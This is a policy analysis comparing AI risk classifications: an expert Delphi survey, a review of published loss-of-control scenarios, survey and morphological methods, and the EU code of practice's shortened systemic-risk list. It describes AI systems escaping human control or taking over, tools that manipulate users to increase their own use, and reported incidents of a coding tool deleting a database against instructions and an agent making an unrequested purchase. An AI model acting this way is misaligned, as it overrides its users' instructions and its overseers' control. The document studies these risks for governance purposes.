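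The comments partly support the idea that the scale missed something. One expert feared that people would gradually stop using their own judgement in medicine, education and government, and would find this very hard to reverse. The deaths or financial losses this would cause by 2030 are hard to estimate. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching a threshold than a slow social change doing so. Publishing both rankings helps because a reader who saw only the severity scores would probably dismiss overreliance.

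The ranking by concern may depend on how the risks were divided into categories. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, compared with about 12.5% expected if each expert had picked three categories at random. Disinformation and influence received 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer agree on basic facts, received 21.6%. These last two are closely related, and between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts chose at least one of them, depending on how many chose both. A taxonomy that combined them might have had a different top concern.

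### The case for 24 categories

Saeri and colleagues accept that their groupings "may have masked important distinctions within each category". Their example is the weapons and cyberattacks category, which includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. They kept the 24 categories because they thought a finer division would have overburdened the panel.

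On average, each expert claimed knowledge of about eight categories. For each of these, the survey asked them to distribute 100 points twice, rate how vulnerable and how responsible seven groups were (such as AI developers and users), and rate how vulnerable 14 industries were. That comes to about 17 distributions and 236 other ratings per person. Splitting each category in two would have doubled the work, and more people might have dropped out.

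Narrower categories would also have left fewer qualified raters for each question. If the 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks had split evenly into specialists in malware, bioweapons and autonomous weapons, each group would have had 28 members. With the same spread of opinion, the margin of error would have grown from about 6 points to about 11. Precise averages for broad categories can be more useful than very uncertain ones for narrow categories, at least for a first look at the whole field.

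These arguments are weaker for the few categories where the distinctions matter most. The organisers could have kept the 24 categories and asked the experts who rated weapons and cyberattacks for separate chances of a catastrophic cyberattack and a catastrophic pandemic, without repeating all the questions about industries. Saeri and colleagues suggest that later work should examine variation within the highest-priority categories. A short follow-up question about deaths above 100 million could also have addressed the open-ended top level, even though the organisers decided that adding a level to the whole survey would take too much effort.

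### Summaries written by language models

Saeri and colleagues used language models to help summarise the experts' comments, and people checked the results. In the later rounds, panellists saw these summaries above the original comments. A summary that omitted a minority argument could have affected how the panel revised its ratings, in addition to any pressure to conform.

The most direct evidence of this problem comes from the 2025 experiment described earlier, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which found that summaries represented minority opinions less well than others and that the order of the opinions affected the summaries. The researchers tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Another language model scored the summaries, after being trained on ratings from 3,600 people and tested on those of 900 others. Its scores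 for individual summaries had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement, although it did better at ranking models. The pattern across the 18 models is therefore more convincing than the exact size of any gap. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites this experiment as a reason for concern but adds no new test.

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested five language models on debates in the European Parliament. The summaries tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate, represented speakers of languages other than English less accurately, and gave better results for parties left of centre. Asking a model to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not help. Summarising each speech separately before combining the summaries reduced the bias against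 speakers in the middle for every model, but differences by language and party remained. An organiser could use the same method for a panel's comments, so that a dissenting comment isn't left out because of where it falls in the list.

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compared summaries of people's life stories across demographic groups. One model's summaries stayed closer in meaning to the original stories for white men than for Black men and women. Another model's summaries were least faithful for Black men. The models were small, and the experiment is less relevant to expert opinion because it compared groups of people rather than common and unusual opinions.

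None of this shows that the summaries in the Delphi study left anyone out. The panel could read the original comments, and the one severity summary reproduced in the supplement, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, includes a minority view. Most of that summary describes experts who were worried or who doubted that cheap precautions would be enough, but it also includes the view of some experts that AI has no real goals and that the risk is implausible with current designs. At least one panellist quoted the sceptics' argument from the summary in a later comment and explained why they disagreed with it.

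## Forty published scenarios of losing control of AI

The experts in the 2025 Delphi study rated ready-made categories, so most of the scenarios they had in mind went unrecorded. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, started with written scenarios instead. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) searched 130 works for accounts of people losing control of an AI system and found 40. They estimated the monetary cost of 12, plotted only those on a graph, and used them to work out what "loss of control" means.

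### From 130 works to 12 prices

The works came from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and most did not use the phrase "loss of control". A passage counted as a scenario if it explained how an outcome came about, either as a story or as a detailed argument. A scenario counted as loss of control if it fitted any of four published definitions. The definition in the International AI Safety Report is strict, requiring "no clear path to regaining control". A US Senate bill has a looser definition, which covers cases where a system goes against its instructions.

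Stix and colleagues then tested whether the 40 scenarios that passed these two tests were concrete, meaning that they could estimate what the outcome would cost. Twelve passed. For six of these, they found an existing estimate for a similar event, and for the other six they made their own rough calculation. In one scenario, an AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons, "throwing the world into chaos". Stix and colleagues assumed a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 and estimated its cost at $14.4 trillion.

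Stix and colleagues plot 12 scenarios on a graph of severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harm it has started. They could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes, and every scenario falls on the diagonal. As a result, readers can't distinguish a devastating but brief disaster from a milder one that nobody can stop. Stix and colleagues consider severity and persistence nearly equivalent for these scenarios, and suggest that later research look at cases where the two measures differ.

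They defined three degrees of loss of control:

| Degree | Meaning | Scenarios plotted | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | 0 | Below $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | 8 | $3 billion to $120 trillion |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | 4 | $543.5 trillion |

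The middle category is so broad that its most expensive scenario costs 40,000 times as much as its cheapest. The category includes both an email assistant that makes Americans more anxious and a pandemic that kills at least a quarter of humanity. The graph uses a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, on which that pandemic scores about 96 and extinction scores 100. The separate "strict" label therefore marks a difference between them that is barely visible on the scale, but no label separates the pandemic from the email assistant. Stix and colleagues expect later work to divide the middle category further.

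They also sorted the 12 scenarios into seven groups by outcome, such as engineered pandemics or economic disruption. They did not group them by cause, because most scenarios had several causes that they could not separate consistently. This omission matters less for their own recommendations, which are to restrict where organisations use AI systems, what those systems can access and what they are allowed to do. Such restrictions can help whatever the cause. A reader who wanted to know how many of the 40 scenarios began with competitive pressure would have to go back to the sources.

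### What the price test left out

Stix and colleagues do not list the 28 scenarios that failed the price test, so readers can't count how many were slow or diffuse. One of their sources, Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), allows a partial check. It classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible and whether they meant to do harm. It illustrates the first four of its six types with seven short stories, only two of which supplied scenarios for the graph.

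Both of those stories are slow, so slowness alone did not disqualify a scenario. In "The Production Web", automated companies increasingly trade with one another until they no longer need people, and the change is too gradual to provoke a collective response. The story appears on the graph twice because it has two endings, one in which people shut the companies down at great cost and one in which humanity dies out. In "The Cynical Email Helper", an assistant learns that people accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous, and over several years many of them become too distrustful of others.

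"The Corrupt Mediator" is one of the five stories missing from the graph. Governments use an AI tool to negotiate treaties, and the tool learns to increase its own use. It settles short-term disputes but produces increasingly complicated agreements, until the governments depend on it to handle foreign affairs. Trade declines and wars become more frequent. This is surely worse than nervous emailing, but there is no obvious past event to base a price on. Another missing story describes a chatbot whose advice leads whole groups of friends to leave their jobs or universities.

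Stix and colleagues don't say which test removed each story, and some may have been removed because they didn't qualify as loss of control. Still, the two that passed end in harms whose costs researchers have already estimated, economists for depressions and health researchers for anxiety disorders. Diffuse outcomes without such estimates probably failed more often than others, however quickly they arrived.

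The researchers deliberately excluded one diffuse outcome, human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide their own future, because they considered it too uncertain. Their reading list includes a 2025 paper on this subject by Kulveit and colleagues, but the graph contains nothing from it. Disempowerment appears in the graph only where it ends in extinction. Two of the four extinction scenarios come from arguments about disempowerment by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith, who each name extinction as one form it could take. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is easy to price. They averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, with an older estimate of $600 trillion.

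Even for the slow scenarios that passed, the prices left out much of the duration. The shutdown in "The Production Web" leads to "decades of economic dislocation", but its price of $16.7 trillion is 15% of one year's world output, a share based on the first three years of the Great Depression. Losing 15% of today's output every year for 20 years would cost $334 trillion. The price for "The Cynical Email Helper", $6.32 billion, also covers one year of medical costs. Stix and colleagues describe both estimates as conservative, but the prices also had to represent persistence, and slow scenarios should score highest on persistence.

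### Does loss of control begin at $1.4 billion?

None of the 12 scenarios costs less than $3 billion. Stix and colleagues infer from this that "loss of control" excludes events that cost less than $1.4 billion, and therefore everything AI systems have done so far. The threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, a figure the researchers adjusted for inflation. The $1 billion threshold was the highest economic threshold in the assessment, compared with $100 million for floods and earthquakes.

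Stix and colleagues' choice of works could have produced this pattern by itself. They looked for writing about the implications of future AI progress, much of which concerns catastrophe, and people who write about catastrophes have little reason to describe a small mishap in detail. They would have found plenty of small cases in news reports, including two that they discuss. In one, a coding tool wiped a company's database after being told not to change anything. In the other, an AI agent bought eggs for $31 when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest. The researchers accept that one of their four definitions, read literally, would include both. On their scale, the egg purchase would score about 10, far below the threshold of 62.

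The price test could have added to the effect. Suppose ten of the 40 scenarios were below the threshold. If the 12 on the graph were a random selection, the chance of missing all ten would be only 1.5%, and the empty corner would be good evidence. But suppose writers describe minor harms so briefly that each of the ten has a 5% chance of passing the price test, while each of the other 30 has a 40% chance. About 12 scenarios would still pass, but there would be a 60% chance that none of them was below the threshold.

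The gap above the threshold also depends on some loose assumptions. To price "The Cynical Email Helper", the researchers assumed that the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder would rise by one percentage point, a figure that isn't in the story. A rise of 0.2 points would cost about $1.3 billion a year and put the scenario below the threshold.

A better argument for a threshold, which doesn't need the graph, is that officials who treat every deleted file as a loss of control will soon stop paying attention. Stix and colleagues worry about this kind of "crying wolf", and a government can reasonably reserve the term "loss of control" for emergencies. But a minor failure and a serious one may have the same cause. A system that ignores an instruction about a database might also ignore one about a power grid. The researchers recognise that some deviations could be early warnings, but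 they set deviations aside for the rest of their report.

### Dividing one catastrophe among six options

An earlier survey counted slow scenarios separately. In 2021 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 responded. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened, then divide the probability among five types of scenario and "other". In the first type, a single hostile AI system rapidly takes over the world. In the second, many systems that seek influence eventually escape human control. In the third, systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society. The fourth is a war made worse by AI, and the fifth is deliberate misuse of AI.

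The median answer for each named type was between 10% and 12.5%, so the gradual type received about as much weight as the sudden takeover. Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. For every named type, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one type 5% or less. The middle half of the answers covered a range 15 to 31 percentage points wide, depending on the option. The six medians add up to between 70% and 83%, although each person divided 100% among the options, because a median doesn't reflect how strongly a minority favours a type. The averages for the named types were higher, from 15% to 18%.

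Respondents gave "Other" the most weight, with a median of 20% and an average of 25%, even though people tend to underestimate residual categories. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind. Most of these had never appeared in a public write-up, so a review of published scenarios, like the one by Stix and colleagues, could not have found them.

These figures are less precise than they look. The types overlapped, and the definition of a catastrophe due to AI was so broad that it could include a nuclear war that better AI would have prevented. Respondents' median rating of their own confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

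### Rating the parts of a scenario

Researchers can also avoid forcing scenarios into a few types by asking about their parts. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress, the degree of international competition and the kind of technical failure. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions, 47 in all. They asked people from AI companies, universities, government and online forums to rate each condition separately, and received 42 sets of ratings for impact and 79 for likelihood.

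Choosing one condition from each dimension gives about 15 million possible futures. This method, called morphological analysis, can produce combinations that nobody has yet written as a story. To reduce the number, Kilian and colleagues combined conditions in pairs and averaged their ratings, which gave 1,120 pairs. They then used k-means, an algorithm that sorts items around a chosen number of centres, to form four groups, and wrote four scenarios from them.

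Averaging is a poor way to combine conditions. Respondents gave AI with general abilities a likelihood of 51% and a competitive race to develop it 55%, so the pair received 53%. But the chance of both occurring can't exceed 51%, the chance of the less likely one. The ratings for three mutually exclusive dates for advanced AI add up to 151%, so they weren't true probabilities anyway. Averaging also hides dangerous interactions. A sudden leap in AI capability had an impact rating of 88 out of 100 and an arms race had 86, so the pair scored 87. Respondents who thought the combination would be far worse than either condition alone had no way to show it.

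The method did preserve an extreme scenario. The algorithm grouped pairs with similar ratings instead of similar subjects, so it put several of the severe but less likely conditions together. In that scenario, "Emergence", an arms race leads to a sudden leap in capability within 20 years. Because the ratings are published, readers can also disagree with one part of a scenario and keep the rest. Researchers still use morphological analysis. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) combined it with expert consultation to produce five scenarios for policymakers.

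### Seven attributes and a pathway

The same idea works for existing scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk by seven attributes and a causal pathway from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to its consequences. The table applies the seven attributes to "The Corrupt Mediator", the story missing from the graph.

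| Attribute | Question | The Corrupt Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | No |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | It succeeds at increasing its own use |
| Entity | Do humans, AI or both cause the harm? | Both, since governments accept the tool's proposals |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause it, or several interacting? | Several |
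| Linearity | Is there a simple chain of causes, or a feedback loop? | A loop, as complex treaties increase dependence on the tool |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved? | No, it reaches traders and civilians |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a result of one? | A result, since the wars follow from the dependence |

In the pathway, the hazard is a negotiating tool trained to increase its own use, the event is governments coming to depend on it, and the consequences are less trade and more war. None of these steps requires the tool to have a price.

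A single label such as "international conflict" would record only the last step. The pathway also shows what the story has in common with others. In "The Cynical Email Helper" and a third story by Critch and Russell, about a company that automatically tests changes to its product, the software also learns to increase use at its users' expense. The three stories end in war, distrust and a harmful monopoly, so classifying them by outcome would separate them. Measuring whether a product benefits people, separately from how much they use it, could help in all three.

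Attributes can also separate scenarios that share a name. Chin codes sudden loss of control as caused by a single AI system through a direct chain of events, and gradual loss of control as the result of many agents and feedback loops. The main safeguard against the sudden kind is to stop development before a system becomes too capable. Stopping development is harder to justify for the gradual kind, where the hazard is useful AI that people want, so the work is mostly managing how society adopts it and supporting people who lose their livelihoods.

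Scenarios still need a subject label as well as the seven attributes. Chin gives cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons the same code on six of the seven, although they require very different defences. The scheme also omits likelihood and severity, so an analyst looking for tail risks would have to rate both separately.

### The price of more detail

Coding 40 scenarios on seven attributes takes 280 judgements, compared with 40 for putting each scenario in one category, and drawing pathways takes further work. The attributes allow 192 combinations, so most would contain no scenarios, and someone would soon have to group the results again to explain them to a minister.

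Agreement is also harder to reach. If two coders agree on each attribute 90% of the time, independently of the other attributes, they will agree on all seven only 48% of the time. They could easily differ on "The Corrupt Mediator". The tool succeeds at increasing its own use but fails at making lasting peace, so coders could defend either answer on competency. One coder might see a single agent because one company makes the tool, while another might count every government that uses it.

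Even one person's coding can be inconsistent. Chin codes competency and order as "variable" in the main discussion of gradual loss of control, but as "competent" and "first-order" in the paper's summary table. These are two of the seven attributes. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

Disagreeing over one attribute matters less than disagreeing over a single label, because the coders still agree on the other six and can see where they differ. An organiser with little time could have two people code only the attributes that would change the response, such as whether anyone intends harm and whether there is a feedback loop. If the two disagree, the organiser could publish both answers.

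## The EU code of practice: how four systemic risks were chosen

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to having legal force than the AI risk classifications described so far, which have none. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to always assess four risks from its most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The first draft listed six risks, including large-scale discrimination. The drafts are public, so readers can trace what happened to the two risks missing from the final list.

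### A voluntary code for a binding duty

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines these as risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risks must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Much of the dispute over the code's list of systemic risks is about the phrase "specific to".

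These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. The code is voluntary and not legally binding, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way to show compliance. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its own text. A company that doesn't sign has the same duty under the Act and must show compliance in another way.

### From six risks to four

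The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society sent comments. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The Commission published the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The final text followed in July.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
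|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Merged into loss of oversight | No separate entry | Partly in loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed | Optional | An example to consider |
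| Other risks, such as privacy | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Examples to consider |

The main list of risks only got shorter as the code was revised, but the duty to look beyond it was alternately strengthened and weakened. Under the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), companies "may" identify further risks. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) committed them to considering a list of additional risks. The third draft made considering those risks optional, and the final text requires companies to search for additional risks.

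The merger of automated AI research is easy to defend. In the second draft, the chairs explained that a model's capabilities are not risks in themselves, and doing AI research is a capability. It could hasten both a loss of control and the arrival of models that help people build weapons. The final text therefore also includes it in a separate list of "sources" of risk, which companies use when they look for risks of any kind. This is a sensible way to record something that can contribute to several risks. The list also includes collusion between AI systems and weak human oversight. It leaves out competitive pressure, perhaps because the code addresses each company separately.

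Some categories kept their headings but changed in scope, so comparing the headings alone would miss what was lost or added. In the first draft, manipulation covered misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", all of which can happen without anyone intending them. The final version covers "strategic distortion" of people's behaviour or beliefs. The CBRN category widened from attacks alone to attacks and accidents.

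The first draft also described risks by eight attributes, among them intent, visibility, speed and whether the causes form a feedback loop. This resembles Chin's scheme in the previous section. The second draft replaced the attributes with a shorter set of features that count in favour of treating a risk as systemic. Speed was a neutral description in the first draft, with "gradual" as one of its values. In the second, only high speed counts in a risk's favour, although a gradual risk can still have being hard to reverse counted.

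### The reasons the chairs gave

The second draft set out how the chairs had chosen the list. Besides the legal definition and features such as speed, they used three practical tests. The risk had to be recognised in major international frameworks, the model's developer had to be able to assess it, and someone had to have shown that at least part of it could be assessed.

These criteria are reasonable for a document that companies must be able to follow, but they make unfamiliar risks less likely to be chosen. The first resembles the rule in the opening section that drops any theme with fewer than three mentions. The third favours risks for which tests already exist, and companies have less reason to develop tests for a risk that isn't on the list.

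Large-scale discrimination was still on the list in December, so the practical tests don't explain why it was dropped in March. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from campaign groups and academics, describes three arguments people had made for the change. One, which the letter attributes to the chairs' explainer, was that building on safety frameworks many companies already used would keep compliance easy. Another was that harm to people's rights shows up more clearly in finished products than in the models underneath them. The third was that a systemic risk has to result from high-impact capabilities.

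The letter's signatories opposed all three arguments, so their summary may be ungenerous. But the chairs later made the last argument themselves. In a statement accompanying the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said the "core component" of the Act's definition is that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

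### Thirteen categories beside the final four

Eight days after the first draft appeared, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, published a much longer list. They screened 1,781 documents, selected 86 and identified 13 categories of systemic risk, along with 50 sources that contribute to them. They used the AI Act's definition and hoped to inform the code. Here is roughly how the final code treats their categories:

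| Treatment in the final code | Categories in the longer taxonomy |
|---|---|
| At least partly within the four listed risks | Control, democracy, information, security, warfare |
| Among the types or examples for the further search | Discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, harms to non-humans, power |
| Neither | Governance, irreversible change |

Even the first row overstates how much the code covers. Uuk's security category includes arms races and geopolitical instability, which go well beyond cyberattacks. Uuk's control category covers AI systems in general, while the code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down "a model". That wording suits a single rogue system but fits "The Production Web" poorly, because in that story many automated companies gradually stop needing people and no particular model has to escape.

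Two categories are missing from the code's four systemic risks, for different reasons. The code keeps irreversible change as a feature that helps a risk qualify as systemic. Governance, meaning the failure of regulators to keep up, is hard for a developer to test for in its own model.

The comparison doesn't show that the code should have had 13 entries. For this first version, Uuk and colleagues reviewed the papers quickly and recorded which risks academics discuss, without judging how plausible or severe they are. They found that systemic risks tend to build up over time and rarely have a single source. By contrast, a company can look for most of the four listed risks by testing one model before release. The code is unusual among the cases in this report because its short list keeps several of the extreme outcomes and leaves out slower or more diffuse harms.

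### What a place on the list changes

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to write scenarios of how each risk they identify could cause harm, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Qualified outsiders usually have to test the model too, and the company must keep monitoring it after release.

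The company must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. For the four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must then estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. It then reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

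Nearly all of this also applies to a further risk once the developer has identified it, except that the developer can use a different standard of acceptability if tiers don't suit that risk. The list mainly settles whether a risk counts as systemic. A developer has to assess the risk of a cyberattack before it can conclude that its model poses little danger of one. But it can decide at the start that an unlisted risk isn't systemic, and then it doesn't have to do most of the work.

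### Taking discrimination through the procedure

Suppose a new model screens job applications for thousands of employers. It handles 10 million applications a year, of which 2 million come from members of an ethnic minority. Equally qualified applicants should have a 10% chance of an interview, but the model gives the minority applicants an 8% chance, so they lose 40,000 interviews a year.

The developer first lists risks that could be systemic. The code names non-discrimination among the examples that signatories "will draw upon", so the developer can't overlook it. The developer must also consider past incidents, what it learned from monitoring similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the EU's panel of independent scientists.

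Next, the developer examines the nature and sources of the risk. The code's list of sources includes discriminatory bias and the number of people who use a model. The code then gives three essential characteristics of a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale.

The 40,000 lost interviews are good evidence for the first two, but the third is debatable. If an older, weaker model had exactly the same bias, the developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. But if employers had trusted the older model with only 100,000 applications a year, a fifth of them from the minority, those applicants would have lost only 400 interviews. The new model does a hundred times as much harm because it is good enough for employers to hand over the whole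 job, so the risk does depend on its capabilities.

The code gives some guidance on doubtful cases. Signatories agree to interpret the criteria in good faith, taking into account the probability and severity of harm and how quickly people are adopting the models. The sources of risk also include "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Still, two honest developers could reach opposite answers, and the one that answers "no" would have much less work to do.

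If the developer answers "yes", the rest is fairly straightforward. It could send the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and measure the gap in results. Capability tiers make little sense for bias, so the developer could set a maximum gap instead, say half a percentage point. A model with a two-point gap would fail, and the developer would have to fix it or restrict its use in hiring before release.

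If the developer answers "no", it must still explain in its report to the AI Office how it searched for further risks. The AI Office can question a weak explanation, or send the developer evidence of bias that it must consider next time. But the developer may never run the paired test, which is the best way to measure how large the problem is. The procedure will catch a well-documented risk more reliably than one that nobody has measured.

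### The dispute over the narrowing

Objections to the list began with the first draft. CDT (2024), a digital-rights organisation, complained that it neglected proven harms to people's rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". This is a good reason to add discrimination to the list, but it does little to justify dropping other risks. Tail risks nearly always have an unclear likelihood, and Britain's planners made a harmful mistake when they modelled their second disease scenario on a past outbreak.

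The third draft drew stronger criticism. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) argued that mass adoption of a model can create a systemic risk, whatever the model's capabilities. Two members of the drafting working group wrote it with a former European Parliament adviser who had helped write the Act. They took the change as a sign of pressure from companies. The Act's lead negotiators had made a similar argument about adoption in a public letter to the Commission. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It appeared to fall below the Act's threshold for computing power, but the EU could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, partly because of how many people used it. Under the third draft, DeepSeek could then have signed the code without ever assessing R1 for bias.

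Both sides can find support in the Act. Its definition requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, as the chairs say. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that the chairs read this too narrowly, as requiring a causal link. But the Act's introductory text, which explains what the articles are for, lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international bodies have identified, and says that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what they meant, though they wrote it after the Act had passed.

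There is also a practical case for a short list. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of testing. A team testing one risk at a time would need at least 80 business days for four risks and 260 for 13, which is about a working year. Larger companies can run tests in parallel, but qualified testers are scarce, and a company required to test for 13 risks might do all of them badly. Other laws also cover some risks, such as discrimination in hiring. Anti-discrimination law already applies to employers, and the AI Act has separate rules for AI systems used in recruitment. Employers also have information that the developer of a general model lacks, such as which jobs they are filling and who applied.

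The signatories of the open letter reply that the Act gives developers their own duty, whatever the law requires of others. This is persuasive where only the developer can fix the problem. If a bias comes from the training data, thousands of employers would each have to find and work around it, whereas the developer might correct it once.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its response to the first draft, that the listed categories would take effort away from risks with better evidence. It also feared that developers would handle those risks badly by testing models without regard to how people use them. Its comments on the third draft raised concerns about defining risks "outside of an established scientific consensus" (Hugging Face). On this view, moving discrimination back onto the list would not have solved the problem.

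The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) referred to "selecting" risks significant enough to assess, and critics objected in the open letter that this turned an investigation into a choice. The final text partly met their objections by restoring a structured search. It could have gone further, with modest extra effort, by requiring companies to assess discrimination while letting them choose a standard other than capability tiers, as it already does for unlisted risks.

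Which risks the search covers now depends on the Commission. The chairs want the Commission to announce that it will apply the systemic-risk rules only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. If it agrees, a developer could more safely leave out the biased hiring model. The chairs also recommend reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, which would allow discrimination and other omitted risks to be reconsidered.

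### What companies and policy documents cover

There is little evidence that companies look beyond the list, and most of it predates the final code. The open letter of March 2025 examined the company safety frameworks that the chairs had cited as models, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It found that only one made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that many, including Google's and Meta's, omitted bias and discrimination. Its signatories were campaigning for a longer list, and a company may address bias under another policy. Still, if the chairs based the list partly on what companies already assessed, their later agreement with it is weak evidence that the list is complete.

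The reports that signatories send to the AI Office could provide better evidence. Each report has to describe the company's search for further risks, so the AI Office could count how many companies identified any and list the risks they found. It could publish the totals without revealing anything about a particular model.

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (MIT AI Risk Repository, April 2026) reports that researchers have mapped more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. It gives no figures for the risks that the documents leave out. Readers of such a map will need to know whether it separates a passing mention of a risk from a duty to address it. All three drafts of the code and the final text mention discrimination, so a map that recorded only mentions would show no change on discrimination between them.
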